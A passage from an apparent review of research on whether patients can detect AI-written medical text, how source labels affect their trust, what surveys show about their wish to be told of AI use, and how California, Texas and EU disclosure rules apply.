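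The 31 points in the ChatGPT test are about what we would expect if people recognised three replies in ten and guessed the rest. In the clinical notes test, the two physicians labelled 61.7% of the human notes and 63.3% of the AI notes as human. Both columns are necessary because the first figure alone would suggest modest skill.

People did worse on the HealthTap questions than in the ChatGPT test, even though the HealthTap answers came from the older model, so progress in AI cannot explain the difference. The money may have made readers in the ChatGPT test more careful, and the single doctor in that test may have had a recognisable style.

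### Repeats with newer models

Later studies do not show that people have improved with practice at telling them apart. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, gave 275 Australians part of a conversation between a doctor and a woman caring for her grandmother, who had dementia. Participants then read two summaries of it, one by a general practitioner and one by GPT-4. Only 53.8% identified the AI's summary, which is within the margin of error of guessing. But everyone judged the same two summaries, and another pair could easily have produced a different figure, given how much the results varied between questions in the ChatGPT test.

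*Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more lopsided result. In Shanghai, 519 health professionals and relatives of children with asthma each read five answers about the disease, either all from a guide by human experts or all written by GPT-4o. Of those who read the experts' answers, 80.6% correctly said a human wrote them, but only 7.3% of those who read GPT-4o's answers recognised them as AI.

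These percentages don't belong in the table above because participants apparently had more than two sources to choose from, so chance would not be 50%. They suggest that most readers assumed a professional had written whatever they read. That was reasonable for tidy educational material, especially as a specialist in children's lung disease had already removed 13 unsatisfactory items.

However, some readers can recognise AI text. The physicians who judged the radiation oncology answers did so fairly reliably, perhaps because they knew how colleagues write about their field. *Confidence without consensus*, a 2026 urology study, reports that earlier results for medical research abstracts ranged from reasonable accuracy to almost complete failure.

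### The signs people look for

Shekar and colleagues did not ask participants how they had decided, but researchers in other studies did. People in the Australian survey mostly attributed a summary to AI because of its style, saying that it seemed to follow a template or "feels more emotionless". They rarely pointed to a medical error.

Such signs can easily mislead, because AI text is often warmer than people expect. In the same survey, 61.8% found GPT-4's summary more empathetic than the doctor's. Some liked that it used people's names, and one reader noticed that it said the grandmother "has" dementia where the doctor had written "suffers from". A reader who expects machines to be cold would attribute the doctor's summary to the AI.

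Physicians can also misjudge whether a text was written by AI or a doctor. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes a test of CaBot, an AI that discusses difficult cases. Five physicians read 62 discussions of possible diagnoses, half by CaBot and half by doctors writing for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They identified the source correctly only 26% of the time. One physician praised the "human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and found "AI speech patterns" in the doctor's.

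The physicians scored so far below the 50% expected from guessing that they must have noticed real differences between the texts and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. They read the discussions in pairs, so the 62 judgements were not fully independent, but even 31 independent judgements would rarely be wrong this often by chance.

Length is another sign. In the radiation oncology study, the longer a clinician's answer was, the less likely physicians were to recognise it as a clinician's. This sign is useful only while doctors write more briefly than AI, and a clinic could remove it by asking for shorter drafts. Even spelling mistakes may not help much. One HealthTap doctor misspelt "circulation" in a reply about taping fingers, yet people did no better than chance at identifying answers from that service.

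### Rating answers without knowing the source

In their second experiment, Shekar and colleagues asked another 96 people to rate the answers without mentioning their source. The ratings below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5, except for the share who called an answer valid.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
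| Easy to understand | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Called it valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |

People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more than the doctors' answers, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Trust in the low-accuracy AI answers fell between the two and did not differ reliably from either. The differences in willingness to follow the advice could also be due to chance.

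Participants gave the low-accuracy answers high ratings, and the paper concludes that people trust inaccurate AI advice too much and might act on harmful advice. But an answer could count as low accuracy even if no physician had found an error in it. Each physician chose "yes", "maybe" or "no" for accuracy, and "maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended on the situation. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as low accuracy.

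The physicians who sorted the answers also knew that an AI had written them, which seems to have made them stricter. The researchers later asked six other physicians to rate AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source. On a scale from 3 to 9, these physicians gave the AI's answers 8.1 for accuracy and the doctors' answers 8.2. Three of the original physicians, who knew the source, gave the AI's answers 7.0 and the doctors' 8.1. The two groups rated the doctors' answers almost the same, so a general difference in strictness is unlikely to explain the gap in their ratings of the AI's answers. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been more accurate than that label suggests.

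Another weakness of the comparison with doctors is that the high-accuracy group contained only AI answers that had passed the physicians' review, while the researchers had not sorted the doctors' answers in this way. It is therefore unsurprising that the high-accuracy AI answers did better. The low-accuracy AI answers did not have this advantage, but they still did at least as well as the doctors' answers.

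Clarity is a likely reason, since people found both groups of AI answers easier to understand than the doctors', some of which read like hurried notes. Length cannot explain the result, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. It might explain results elsewhere, since *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, reports that AI answers tend to be longer than physicians' and that people often judge them more complete or helpful. Physicians matched or beat the AI on some specialised questions and where the advice depended on the patient's context.

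Not every study finds a clear preference for AI text. In the Shanghai study, both professionals and relatives rated GPT-4o's answers slightly higher than the experts' guide, but after correction for the number of comparisons, the differences could be due to chance. A guide that experts have carefully edited is harder to outscore than the quick replies doctors type online.

### Crossing the source with the label

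People who prefer AI text may still dislike the idea of AI. In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that all the answers they would read came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of their actual source. The table gives the average trust ratings.

| | Label "doctor" | Label "AI" | Label "doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI answers | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
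| Low-accuracy AI answers | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |
| Doctors' answers | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |

Participants gave the highest ratings to accurate AI answers attributed to a doctor. Labelling an answer as coming from AI and a doctor, rather than AI alone, brought no clear benefit, as in the label experiment by Reis and colleagues. The labels had little effect on the other ratings, such as completeness.

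The "doctor" label raised trust significantly compared with both other labels for high-accuracy AI answers, but not for low-accuracy ones. The researchers infer that a doctor's name and an accurate answer reinforce each other, but the paper does not report a test of whether the label's effect depended on accuracy. A significant effect for one set of answers and a non-significant effect for the other do not show that the two effects differ, especially when only about 33 people saw each label. It is therefore unclear whether a doctor's name also raises trust in poor advice.

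Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) crossed source and label more systematically in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*. They took health questions from a public collection and used answers of similar length from human professionals or GPT-4. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 in an online survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. About nine in ten participants were under 35.

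| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Online, human text | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| Online, AI text | 4.07 | 3.87 |
| Laboratory, human text | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Laboratory, AI text | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Averaging the ratings separates the effect of the text from the effect of its label. Online, the AI's text averaged 3.97 across both labels and the human text 3.89, a difference of less than 0.1 points. The human label averaged 4.04 across both texts and the AI label 3.82, a difference of about 0.2. In the laboratory, the text had the larger effect, at more than 0.2 points, compared with a little over 0.1 for the label.

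Sun and colleagues suggest that the label may matter more than the actual source, but this holds only for the online survey, and the pattern reversed in the laboratory. A difference in design probably explains why. Online, each participant read either only human answers or only AI answers but saw both labels, so the difference in labels was more noticeable. In the laboratory, everyone read both kinds of text and could compare them. Which effect looks larger may therefore depend on what people can compare, and a patient reading a single message usually has nothing to compare it with.

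In both studies, the AI label lowered trust by a similar amount whether a human or an AI wrote the text.

### What the body adds

In the laboratory study, Sun and colleagues also recorded eye movements, heartbeat, sweating and skin temperature, because people may not accurately report how much they trust something. Beat-to-beat variation in heart rate was greater under the "AI" label, which usually indicates less stress. Skin temperature was also higher, but the researchers interpret this as a sign of stress in one passage and of relaxation in another. They compared several bodily signals between labels without correcting for the number of comparisons, so either difference could be due to chance. None of the signals correlated with the trust ratings.

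Eye movements were more informative. People who trusted an answer less moved their eyes around the rating scale more, as if they were hesitating. The best machine-learning model using eye movements alone correctly distinguished high from low trust ratings 73% of the time. The best model using both eye movements and the bodily signals correctly identified whether the text came from a human or an AI 65% of the time.

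But these are the best scores from twenty combinations of model and data, and picking the best of many attempts exaggerates performance. Several models did worse than chance at identifying the source. So far, the sensor data do not independently confirm that an AI label changes trust, and they do not measure trust well enough to replace a questionnaire.

### AI drafts of replies to patients

The most practical test used replies to messages that patients send through a hospital's website. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Nearly all of the committee's members are current or former patients. Over three weeks, participants received three imaginary exchanges, about a prescription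 refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, with minimal edits by doctors. Each reply was labelled as written by a human, labelled as written by AI, or left unlabelled.

On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.30 points higher for AI-written replies than for doctors' replies, and the feeling of being cared for was 0.43 points higher. Stating that AI wrote the reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with stating that a human wrote it, and by 0.09 points compared with saying nothing. The study found no interaction between the true author and the statement, so adding these effects gives an estimate of satisfaction for each of the six combinations. The table shows these estimates relative to a doctor's reply with no statement.

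| | No statement | "Human" statement | "AI" statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's reply | 0 | +0.04 | −0.09 |
| AI's reply | +0.30 | +0.34 | +0.21 |

The figure of 0.13 is an average over AI-written and doctor-written replies. It measures only the effect of the disclosure statement, so it does not show that patients prefer a doctor's message once they know about the AI. By these estimates, an AI-written reply labelled as such would still satisfy patients more than a doctor's own reply. For a clinic that already uses AI drafts, disclosing this lowers satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with saying nothing, with 78% of ratings satisfied instead of 81%.

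The estimates assume that the effects add up, and Cavalier and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect an interaction. The AI's replies also tended to be longer and more detailed, so part of their advantage may be because busy doctors have little time to write. The negative effect of disclosure was not reliably greater for the possible cancer than for the refill, although the researchers had expected patients to mind AI more when the subject was serious.

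Leaving the author unnamed had almost the same effect as naming a human. The researchers think patients may assume a human author unless told otherwise, which fits the results from Shanghai. If so, a clinic that doesn't disclose that AI wrote an answer benefits from a false belief, even though it has said nothing untrue.

In a follow-up survey, 893 of the participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI by preference. A third of them put the shortest one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke is adopting this wording. Cavalier and colleagues attribute its popularity to its brevity, but participants may also have liked it because it names the doctor as the writer or because it avoids the term "AI". If the AI wrote most of the message and the doctor only glanced at it, the wording would be somewhat misleading. Participants were not asked what they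 understood from it.

### From written replies to the clinic

These results apply best to text that patients read themselves, such as messages and visit summaries. When a patient is diagnosed in a clinic, she sees the doctor but usually not the AI's output. The ophthalmologist in the example gives his conclusion in his own words, so the clear or sympathetic writing that raised the AI's ratings cannot influence his patient.

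The written tests also leave out much of what a doctor can offer. Shekar and colleagues point out that doctors would normally ask for more details before giving advice, but their participants saw only one question and one answer. The HealthTap doctors knew no more about the people asking than the AI did. People who fear that an AI will overlook what is unusual about them are comparing it with a doctor who can examine them and ask questions, so good ratings for AI text in these tests do not show that the fear is misplaced.

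Finally, asking people to guess the source makes them suspect AI. Readers of the HealthTap answers attributed half of the doctors' replies to AI, having just learned that AI was one of the two possible sources. A patient who opens a message signed by her doctor gets no such hint, so surveys are a better guide to how often she would think of AI.

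## Surveys and interviews: what patients know, expect and want to be told

Most American doctors now use AI, but most older patients don't know whether their own doctor does. According to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of the 1,692 physicians who took part in January and February used AI in their work, double the share in 2023. In the same year AARP, an American organisation for older people, surveyed adults aged 50 and over. Only 19% believed that their health care providers used AI, and about six in ten did not know. Just 9% said that a provider had ever explained its use in their care.

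The share of respondents who believed their provider used AI has risen from 8% to 19% since 2024, and the share who did not know has fallen from 75% to about 60%. AARP understates this change when it comments that awareness has "barely moved".

We cannot infer how many patients are mistaken from the gap between doctors and patients, because a doctor who uses AI only to summarise new research counts as a user but may never have used it on a particular patient's case. Summaries and paperwork were the most common uses among doctors. The older adults who thought their providers used AI named similar tasks, most often taking notes during appointments (69%), writing messages to patients (55%) and drafting instructions or care plans after a visit (50%).

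Adults of all ages are similarly unsure. From 22 to 28 June 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults from a nationally representative panel of randomly selected people (Pasquini, *Methodology*, 2026). *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were not sure. Of those who said yes, only 22% felt they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it.

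The 37% who said their provider had not used AI are the most likely to be wrong, because patients can hardly rule out its use, though they can learn of it if their doctor tells them. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 25% said a provider had used AI, compared with 11% of those with no more than a high school diploma, but similar shares of both groups were unsure.

Some patients may not suspect that AI is being used because they have never heard of its medical uses. Phelps, Vossler and colleagues surveyed 313 patients of a public hospital system in San Francisco between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (2026). While 84% knew of commercial AI, only 43% had heard of AI that diagnoses disease. Only 5% of the people invited took part, and most of those were good with technology, so awareness among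 the hospital system's other patients is probably lower.

### How many want to be told

In the Pew survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. Another 16% called it somewhat important, and 7% said it mattered little or not at all.

| Use of AI | Provider should tell me | No need to tell me |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81% | 10% |
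| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% |

A majority wanted to know even about AI used for scheduling. But the demand for disclosure depends on what people think they are being offered. In the AARP survey, nine in ten supported patients' right to know about any AI involved in their treatment, while only 53% said they would want to know if AI had written or helped write a message from their doctor's office. A message matters less than a diagnosis, which may explain part of the difference. People may also support a right they don't expect to use, as many do with the right to see their medical records.

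In the San Francisco survey, 92% of respondents wanted to be notified when AI was used in their clinical care, the highest figure in any of these surveys. It is also the least reliable, because only 5% of those invited responded, and they were probably more interested in medical AI than most patients.

Patients who say they want to be told about every use of AI may not mean this literally. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* reports on online group discussions with 42 US patients in autumn 2022. Two-thirds ticked a box saying it was important that their care team inform them about every use of AI, but some said in the discussions that they did not need to hear about its use in scheduling or notifications.

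Being told about AI is also different from having a choice about it. In the Pew survey, 63% wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had. The sentence that patients at Duke preferred, about a message written "with the support of automated tools", would inform patients but give them no say over whether AI is used.

### What people mean by "comfortable"

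Poll results vary widely on how comfortable people are with medical AI. The lowest figure comes from a Stanford-led analysis of a nationally weighted US survey, which found that about a quarter of adults were comfortable with providers using it (Handler, Nair and colleagues, *Your doctor may already be using AI*, 2026). Pew found that 30% were comfortable and 60% uncomfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026). A poll for Ohio State University's medical centre found that 42% were open to AI in their care (HealthDay, *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care*, 2026).

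Other polls found majorities in favour. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making clinical decisions, as long as a clinician could overrule it. The largest study, led by the Technical University of Munich and published in *JAMA Network Open*, covered patients in hospital radiology departments around the world. Of these patients, 57.6% viewed the general use of medical AI positively, according to Refractor's *AI is everywhere in healthcare now*.

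| Subject of the question | Sample | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Health care providers using AI | US adults, published October 2026 | About 25% comfortable |
| AI in one's own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | 30% comfortable |
| AI assisting with a diagnosis or treatment recommendation | US adults aged 50 and over, 2026 | 38% comfortable |
| AI as part of one's care | 1,007 Americans, January 2026 | 42% open to it |
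| AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions that a clinician can review and override | US adults, published November 2026 | Over half comfortable |
| AI in medicine generally | 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries | 57.6% positive |

Some of the spread in results comes from the answer options. Nearly a third of the people in the analysis by Handler and colleagues chose a neutral answer. If they had been forced to choose and split evenly, about 40% would have counted as comfortable instead of 25%. Neutral answers were even more common on harder questions, such as whether doctors should get second opinions from AI (44%). A poll without a neutral option counts such people as supporters or opponents, though many have probably not made up their minds.

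Mentioning a human check seems to affect patients' comfort more than the size of the AI's role. Gallup's question described AI making decisions, a larger role than in Pew's, yet it drew far more comfort. The most likely reason is that it promised a clinician could overrule the AI. Pew's respondents were also more favourable when a question mentioned human review. About half or more then accepted AI analysing and explaining scans and lab tests, although 60% of the same people were uncomfortable with AI for diagnosis and treatment. These questions also covered different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the human check. Still, the pattern fits the preference for visits with a clinician in the rash experiment by Bracic and colleagues.

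This matters for the claim, which spread in November 2026, that doctors underestimate their patients' openness to AI. Yesil (2026), in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, reports that only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 points below the patients' own answers. But on Pew's question, 30% of adults are comfortable, so the clinicians' guess looks slightly optimistic. Clinicians underestimated their patients only if both groups were thinking of the same safeguard.

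People also answer differently when asked about medicine in general than when asked about their own bodies. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports a Belgian survey of 51 patients with prostate cancer, in which 71% agreed that AI could improve diagnosis of the disease. Only 45% would want such a tool for themselves, while another 45% were uncertain and 10% said no.

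The patients in the 43-country study mostly wanted a combination of doctor and AI. Only 4.4% supported diagnosis by AI alone, and only 6.6% wanted a doctor to diagnose without any AI. Most (72.9%) wanted clinicians to make the final decision. Either of the first two figures could mislead if reported without the other.

### Who is wary, and whether the mood is changing

In the 43-country study, the sickest patients were by far the most negative about medical AI. Among those in very poor health, 55.8% held negative views, compared with 6.6% of those in very good health. Felix Busch, who led the study, suspects that the burden of illness and experience of the health system play a part, but the survey cannot establish why. Very ill people may also judge most things about hospitals more harshly.

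Handler and colleagues found no reliable difference by overall health, perhaps because a survey of the general public reaches few seriously ill people. If the hospital result is right, polls and experiments with mostly healthy volunteers may overstate how accepting of AI the patients who need the most care are.

Education and experience with AI did matter in the US analysis. Among college graduates, 46.3% favoured doctors using AI for second opinions, compared with 14.6% of people without a high school diploma. Of those who had already used AI for their own health care, 36.6% trusted it a lot or a great deal to interpret test results or scans, compared with 10.4% of those who had not. Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who are already comfortable with it may be more likely to try it.

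In the Pew survey, 45% of adults under 30 expected AI to make patients' health worse, up from 29% in 2022. People aged 65 and over were more likely to expect an improvement (42%) than a decline (26%). This gives some support to the age difference in the 2026 advertisement study by Reis and colleagues, where participants under 45 penalised doctors more heavily for using AI than older participants did.

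The overall trend is unclear. In the Ohio State poll, openness to AI fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. With a margin of error of 3.5 points, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance if the earlier poll was about as large. Gallup's survey found patients growing more comfortable, and Pew found little overall change since 2022 in whether people expect AI to improve health. Each organisation asked about something different, so all three could be right. Enthusiasm for AI in general may have faded while people got used to the idea of AI under a doctor's supervision.

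The Ohio State figures may also reflect who took part. HealthDay reports that 51% of adults in that poll had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. West Health (2026) describes a survey of more than 5,500 US adults from October to December 2025, in which one in four said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past 30 days. The 30-day limit may explain much of the gap, but the Ohio State poll may also have included an unusually high share of AI users. If it did, 42% could be too high, since users tend to view AI more favourably.

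### The doctor's tool or another opinion

Polls measure how many people want to be told, but rarely why. Koshmanova and colleagues followed up their survey with interviews and small group discussions with 16 of the patients, and also interviewed 11 physicians. Everyone imagined a future program that would help doctors read prostate scans and avoid unnecessary biopsies.

One patient saw no benefit in being told that his doctor used AI: "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." He compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools he would not ask about either. Another patient wanted to be told, because he would then know that the opinion was the physician's own but also influenced by AI.

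The two patients may disagree less than they seem to, because they may have pictured different kinds of software. Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan is fairly close to a plumber's wrench, which can't diagnose the problem, while software that proposes a diagnosis is closer to a colleague. Readers in the experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues drew the same distinction.

A third patient in the Belgian study wanted to be told about the use of AI so that he could decide whether to go ahead with an intervention. Being told would not satisfy him unless he could also refuse.

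Of the 28 survey respondents who were unsure or unwilling to use AI, about half were highly concerned about losing human connection, and nearly as many about accountability for errors. They worried less about a wrong diagnosis, which was more often a moderate concern. In the interviews, patients found a doctor's mistake easier to accept than a machine's, apparently because a doctor can explain the mistake and take responsibility for it. If so, a doctor who tells such patients "I used AI" would address their concern better by adding "and the decision is mine."

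The physicians disagreed about disclosure. Some regarded it as part of respecting the patient's autonomy, others thought it would confuse people, and several feared harm. Software designed to miss as few cancers as possible also flags many harmless spots, and a patient who sees them may become anxious or ask for an unnecessary biopsy. This is a good reason not to give patients the raw output, but a much weaker reason not to mention that the doctor used AI.

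Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, found a similar split in England. In 2023 they interviewed nine patients, 16 clinicians and five developers about software that interprets ultrasound scans of the heart under stress. Many thought openness about AI was essential for trust. Others believed patients would not need to be told about it once it was routine, and one patient was "not really worried about how that outcome was achieved". A developer pointed out that doctors don't announce when they have looked something up in a book.

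The English patients worried much more than the clinicians or developers that doctors would rely too heavily on the software, accepting its results unchecked or losing their own skills. One patient had the opposite worry and asked whether the AI should be able to force a review when the doctor is not very good. The clinicians' accounts suggest little over-reliance so far. When they disagreed with the software, they followed their own reading, and in some cases further tests revealed serious heart disease in patients whose scans it had rated as normal or low risk. But the software was new and on trial, which gave doctors every reason to check it, and they may check it less once it has been right for a few years.

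These interviews show people's reasons, but samples of 16 and nine patients are too small to show how common each reason is. People may also misjudge their own reactions. In the American discussion groups, most participants said they would not think less of a doctor who disagreed with an AI, and some said they would think more highly of the doctor. But participants in the experiment by Madanay and colleagues gave a radiologist no credit for overruling the AI.

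### Patients who check their doctor with AI

So far the discussion has been about doctors using AI, but patients also consult it themselves, and then they know it is involved. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, mentioned earlier, studied such patients in China through interviews with 48 people who had asked AI about their symptoms and a January 2026 survey of 546 more.

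The interviewees used AI to judge how serious their symptoms were, to prepare questions for the doctor and, afterwards, to make sense of what he had told them. In the survey, people who thought more highly of the AI's explanations also tended to trust doctors more. The researchers traced this link along two routes, with all answers on scales from 1 to 5:

- **Confirmation.** Each extra point for the AI's quality went with 0.69 points more on whether it had helped to validate the doctor's diagnosis, and each of those points went with 0.15 points more trust: 0.69 × 0.15 ≈ 0.10.
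- **Understanding.** Each extra point for quality went with 0.65 points more on understanding the diagnosis, and each of those with 0.20 points more trust: 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13.

Someone who rated the AI at 5 rather than 3 would be expected to trust doctors about half a point more through both routes together (2 × 0.23 = 0.46). Helping patients understand the diagnosis seems to have mattered at least as much as agreeing with it.

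The figures cannot show that AI increased anyone's trust. The survey measured everything at once, and contented people may give high marks to both doctors and software. The AI session and the medical visit did not have to concern the same illness. Everyone surveyed had also seen a health professional in the past six months, so the survey missed the people whose trust is most likely to have fallen, those who had come to rely on AI and stopped going to the doctor.

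Still, the result helps balance the label experiments, in which AI mostly lowered trust. Patients who consult AI themselves get a second opinion and an explanation in plain words, while those who hear that their doctor used AI may get neither and may wonder what the doctor contributed.

### Wanting to know and trusting less

Most people want AI use to be disclosed, yet disclosure often lowers their opinion of the care. In the AARP survey, nine in ten older adults wanted patients to have a right to be informed. When asked how knowing that AI may be involved would affect their trust in the provider, 27% said their trust would decrease, 4% said it would increase, 37% expected no change and 32% said the effect depended on the use. At least 17% of respondents (90 + 27 − 100) must therefore have both supported the right and expected to trust the provider less.

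Patients can want a clinic to tell them about AI and then trust the provider less, without contradicting themselves. They want to be told because they think the clinic owes them that information, while their trust afterwards depends on what they think of the care. Similarly, a person can insist on reading a drug's list of side effects and be less keen on the drug afterwards. Patients would be inconsistent only if they then wished they hadn't been told, and there is no sign of that in the polls.

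If people want to be told about AI in order to judge their care, they should want this most for the uses that bother them most, and on the whole they do. Demand for disclosure was 81% for diagnosis and 56% for scheduling, and fewer older adults in the AARP survey were comfortable with AI assisting in diagnosis (38%) than with AI handling billing documents (54%). The advertisement experiment by Reis and colleagues fits this pattern less well, because administrative AI reduced trust in a doctor about as much as diagnostic AI did. People may not foresee how they will react to a use of AI that they consider harmless in a poll.

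Much of the lost trust may have little to do with accuracy. In the Pew survey, 37% of respondents expected AI to improve patients' health and 36% to worsen it. But 47% expected it to harm the relationship between patients and doctors and 10% to improve it, according to Pasquini's (2026) online summary of *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. A patient who hears that her doctor used AI may believe the diagnosis is as good as ever and still feel that the doctor is more distant.

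Clinics face a conflict because patients want to be told about AI, but telling them may reduce their goodwill. The loss may be smaller than people predict. When researchers at Duke varied the disclosure, stating that AI wrote a message lowered the share of satisfied ratings by three percentage points compared with saying nothing. By contrast, 27% of older adults expected to trust their provider less, although satisfaction with one message is a milder test than trust in a doctor. Staying silent also carries a risk, which the label experiments did not measure because no participant found out later that AI had been involved. Where the law requires disclosure, the clinic can choose only the wording.

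None of these polls followed people to see whether they refused AI, changed doctors or even asked about it. The English heart study provides rare evidence of behaviour. Clinicians at one hospital recalled that very few patients had declined to join the trial of the software, and that those who did were worried about their data. By contrast, 60% of Americans told Pew they were uncomfortable with AI in their care, but the patients in the trial knew that a cardiologist would make the diagnosis.

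## Patients who received AI-assisted care: what they were told and how they responded

What patients are told about AI in their care depends partly on where they live. California and Texas both have disclosure laws, but only California's law can exempt a doctor who reviews the AI's output.

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about a patient's clinical information. Since January 2025, they have had to tell the patient that AI generated the message and how to reach a human. According to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), this requirement does not apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover software that helps a doctor reach a diagnosis, and the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis*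 (2026) notes that the state's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to notify patients about AI.

The exemption makes sense if a doctor's review reliably catches errors, which is doubtful. The board's analysis quotes a legislator who cites a 2023 study in which a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. The legislator's bill, still pending in August 2026, would require clinics to protect their clinicians' independent judgement but would not add a notice for patients.

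Two Texas laws require health care providers to tell patients about their use of AI. Since September 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. They must also review any records that AI creates, but doing so does not exempt them from telling patients. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) added a broader disclosure duty in January 2026, covering AI used in relation to any health care service. Except in emergencies, the patient must receive the notice by the day the service begins. The notice must be clear and in plain language, but it can be given through a link to a web page.

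That second notice must state that the person is interacting with an AI system, which poorly describes the situation of a patient whose doctor ran software on a photograph of her eye. The first law does not specify how doctors should disclose AI use, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*. A general sentence in the registration forms might therefore satisfy it without telling the patient what the AI did or whether the doctor agreed with it.

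In the EU, the AI Act's Article 50(1) covers only patients who deal directly with an AI system. The Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Regulated products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Most of these duties concern how companies build and monitor their systems, so the delay has a limited effect on patients. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide about them covers only stand-alone systems, so it would not normally apply to software that reads retinal photographs, which usually counts as a medical device.

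The table shows whether these rules would require the eye clinic to tell its patient about the AI. National laws such as Italy's can add to the EU's rules.

| | California | Texas | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks her photograph and the doctor decides | No | Yes | No |
| AI drafts a message about her results and the doctor reviews it | No | Probably | No |
| A chatbot answers her medical question and nobody reviews the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

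### What clinics do in practice

Some hospitals tell patients more than the law requires. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?* describes how UC San Diego Health uses AI to draft replies to patients' messages. Each reply includes the sentence "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the doctor's name. California law does not require this disclosure, because a doctor has reviewed the reply. Members of the hospital's AI committee had wondered whether it was necessary, since doctors use other writing shortcuts and mentioning AI might worry people, but they decided to include it. Like the short wording that patients at Duke preferred, the sentence avoids the term "AI".

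Other health systems rely on notices in their patient portals, according to EMARKETER's *Patients want more say in how healthcare providers use AI*, but the notices reach only the patients who read them.

Patients may not be told when AI runs in the background. Schaffernak and colleagues interviewed eye-care professionals, and three ophthalmologists who had used AI on real patients said the patients were unaware of it. Other interviewees disagreed about how much to tell patients, given patients' rights and the short time available. One thought the right explanation could make patients feel safer, because a doctor is "only human" and the machine is an extra check. Another expected patients to react simply because opinions about AI are so divided.

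A senior ophthalmologist in the same study recalled several occasions when his clinic had to override the software to keep patients safe. Once, the software recommended against treatment because it had missed the disease. A patient in that position might well care more about the disagreement than about the clinic's use of AI, but none of the laws above specifically requires a doctor to mention the disagreement.

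### The argument over telling patients

Hospital leaders were still debating whether to disclose AI use to patients in autumn 2026. Bruce (2026), in *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?*, brought together the chief health information officer of Mass General Brigham (a large Boston hospital group), the chief executive of the health technology company K Health, and a cardiologist from ARPA-H (a US government agency that funds health research).

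Much of the wider argument concerns informed consent, the legal rule that doctors must give patients the information a reasonable person would need to accept or refuse care. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a law review article about radiology, makes the best case for disclosure under this rule. Courts already consider the use of a different surgeon, a trainee's participation or a hospital's decision to send a scan elsewhere for reading relevant to consent. The article argues that if a patient may need to know which person judged her case, she also needs to know when a machine substantially shaped the judgement. The proposed rule would apply only when AI is more than a background tool, and it would not entitle patients to a technical explanation or a veto.

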